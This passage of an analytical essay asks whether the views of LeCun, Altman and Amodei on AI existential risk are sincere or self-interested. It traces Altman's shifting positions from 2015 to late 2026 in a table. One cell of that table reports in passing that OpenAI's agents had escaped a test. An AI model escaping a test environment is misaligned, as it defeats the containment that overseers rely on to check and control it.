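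Yann LeCun is the best evidence that someone can dismiss the risk sincerely. In 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." and argued that nobody had the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Dismissing the threat suited Meta, but his doubts about current AI did not, because Meta was spending heavily on language models, which he considered a dead end. He has since left to run his own AI company, which pursues a different approach and which Alexander values at $3 billion, and he still says he isn't worried. His doubts about language models now help his business, but he also held them when they embarrassed his employer, so self-interest probably doesn't explain them.

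His argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI can do far more. He kept the same opinion when his interests changed, but it could still be wrong.

Some experts may dismiss the danger because they have not studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about basic AI safety concepts. This may explain the views of many of LeCun's less famous colleagues, but not his own, since he has debated the subject for years. So the speaker's interest explains Huang's position rather well, the big companies' positions fairly well, and LeCun's badly.

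### Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman is the best person to follow over time because he has changed his position more than once while his company changed around him.

| When | What he said | Politics | OpenAI's position | State of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Few politicians took an interest | Not yet founded, and in need of donors | Each system could do only a narrow range of tasks |
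| May 2023 | A federal agency should license the most capable models | Senators of both parties wanted to hear about rules | Clearly ahead, with GPT-4 | Chatbots had recently become popular |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership | President Trump wanted fewer rules | Strong rivals, and plans for vast data centres | Models could reason through hard problems and do short software jobs |
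| Late 2026 | The industry should "pace the frontier" and agree on limits to capability | Public alarm, a White House accord and a Democratic victory | Stock-market listing postponed, with Anthropic a powerful competitor | AI did a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test |

Altman's 2025 testimony contradicts his 2023 testimony on its face. The licences he had proposed were a form of government approval. By 2025 the best models were much more capable than GPT-4, so by his earlier standard the case for licensing had become stronger.

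Altman could have been sincere and still changed his mind. Chatbots had been widely used for two years without a catastrophe, which might reasonably have made the models of that time seem less dangerous. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best, so a slow approval process risked hurting the United States more than it would have in 2023. He might also have doubted that the new administration would run a licensing agency well.

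The strategic explanation is just as easy to give. In 2023 licences would have burdened competitors trying to catch up. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to keep its lead, needed the government's help to build data centres, and was dealing with a president who disliked regulation.

Politics, OpenAI's interests and the technology all changed between each row and the next, so any of the three could have caused each change in Altman's position. They also affected one another. Better models attracted competitors and investors, and both the models and the money attracted politicians. An observer could attribute a reversal to politics if only the politics had changed that year, but the four rows include no such case, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed. More quotations from the same months would not help.

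Statements from between those dates help a little. In late 2023, shortly before the board dismissed him, Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, so the government was not yet pushing executives to sound cheerful. In September 2024, still before Trump's election, Altman published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction. Politics therefore cannot explain why his tone softened. OpenAI's need for customers and investors might explain it, and so might an honest change of mind.

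Altman's requests to government changed later than his tone. In August 2024 OpenAI still told California that Congress should regulate frontier AI. OpenAI asked for voluntary cooperation, and Altman called an approval requirement disastrous, only after the election. So his requests seem to have changed for different reasons than his view of the danger, or at least how he described it.

OpenAI also shifted back toward warning. In June 2025 Altman wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". That November OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" in a post, and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. The White House was still hostile to regulation, so OpenAI was not following the political mood. It gave the state of AI as its reason.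 But OpenAI asked for no binding rule in that passage, and three months earlier its president, Brockman, had begun funding a campaign for light regulation, so there was still no sign that the company would accept a loss to act on its warning.

By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for outside governance of AI, according to Martindale. Altman has returned to his 2023 warnings more fully than to the remedy he proposed then. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could shut a company out, but in November he and Brockman proposed an agreement among laboratories. Public opinion had also moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. An executive would therefore have reached the same position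 that autumn by following either the evidence or popular opinion.

Altman and Amodei faced the same president, the same Chinese competitors and models of roughly similar power, so neither politics nor technology can explain why their positions on regulation diverged. Amodei's tone softened too. In October 2024 he published an essay of about 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist. But in the spring and summer of 2025, when Altman was telling senators that requiring approval would be disastrous, Amodei was publicly opposing the ban on state AI laws that Trump's allies wanted.

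The remaining explanations are differences between the companies and between the two men. OpenAI sold to hundreds of millions of consumers and had announced its data-centre plans at the White House, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and recruited people who expected it to speak up. Amodei's position therefore hurt him less than it would have hurt Altman. But it made Anthropic powerful enemies, and a company guided only by its interests would have had good reason to keep quiet that year. Altman's reversal is moderate evidence that his policy requests change with circumstances. It is much weaker evidence that he never believed in the danger, since he had described it in public before he had a company to protect.
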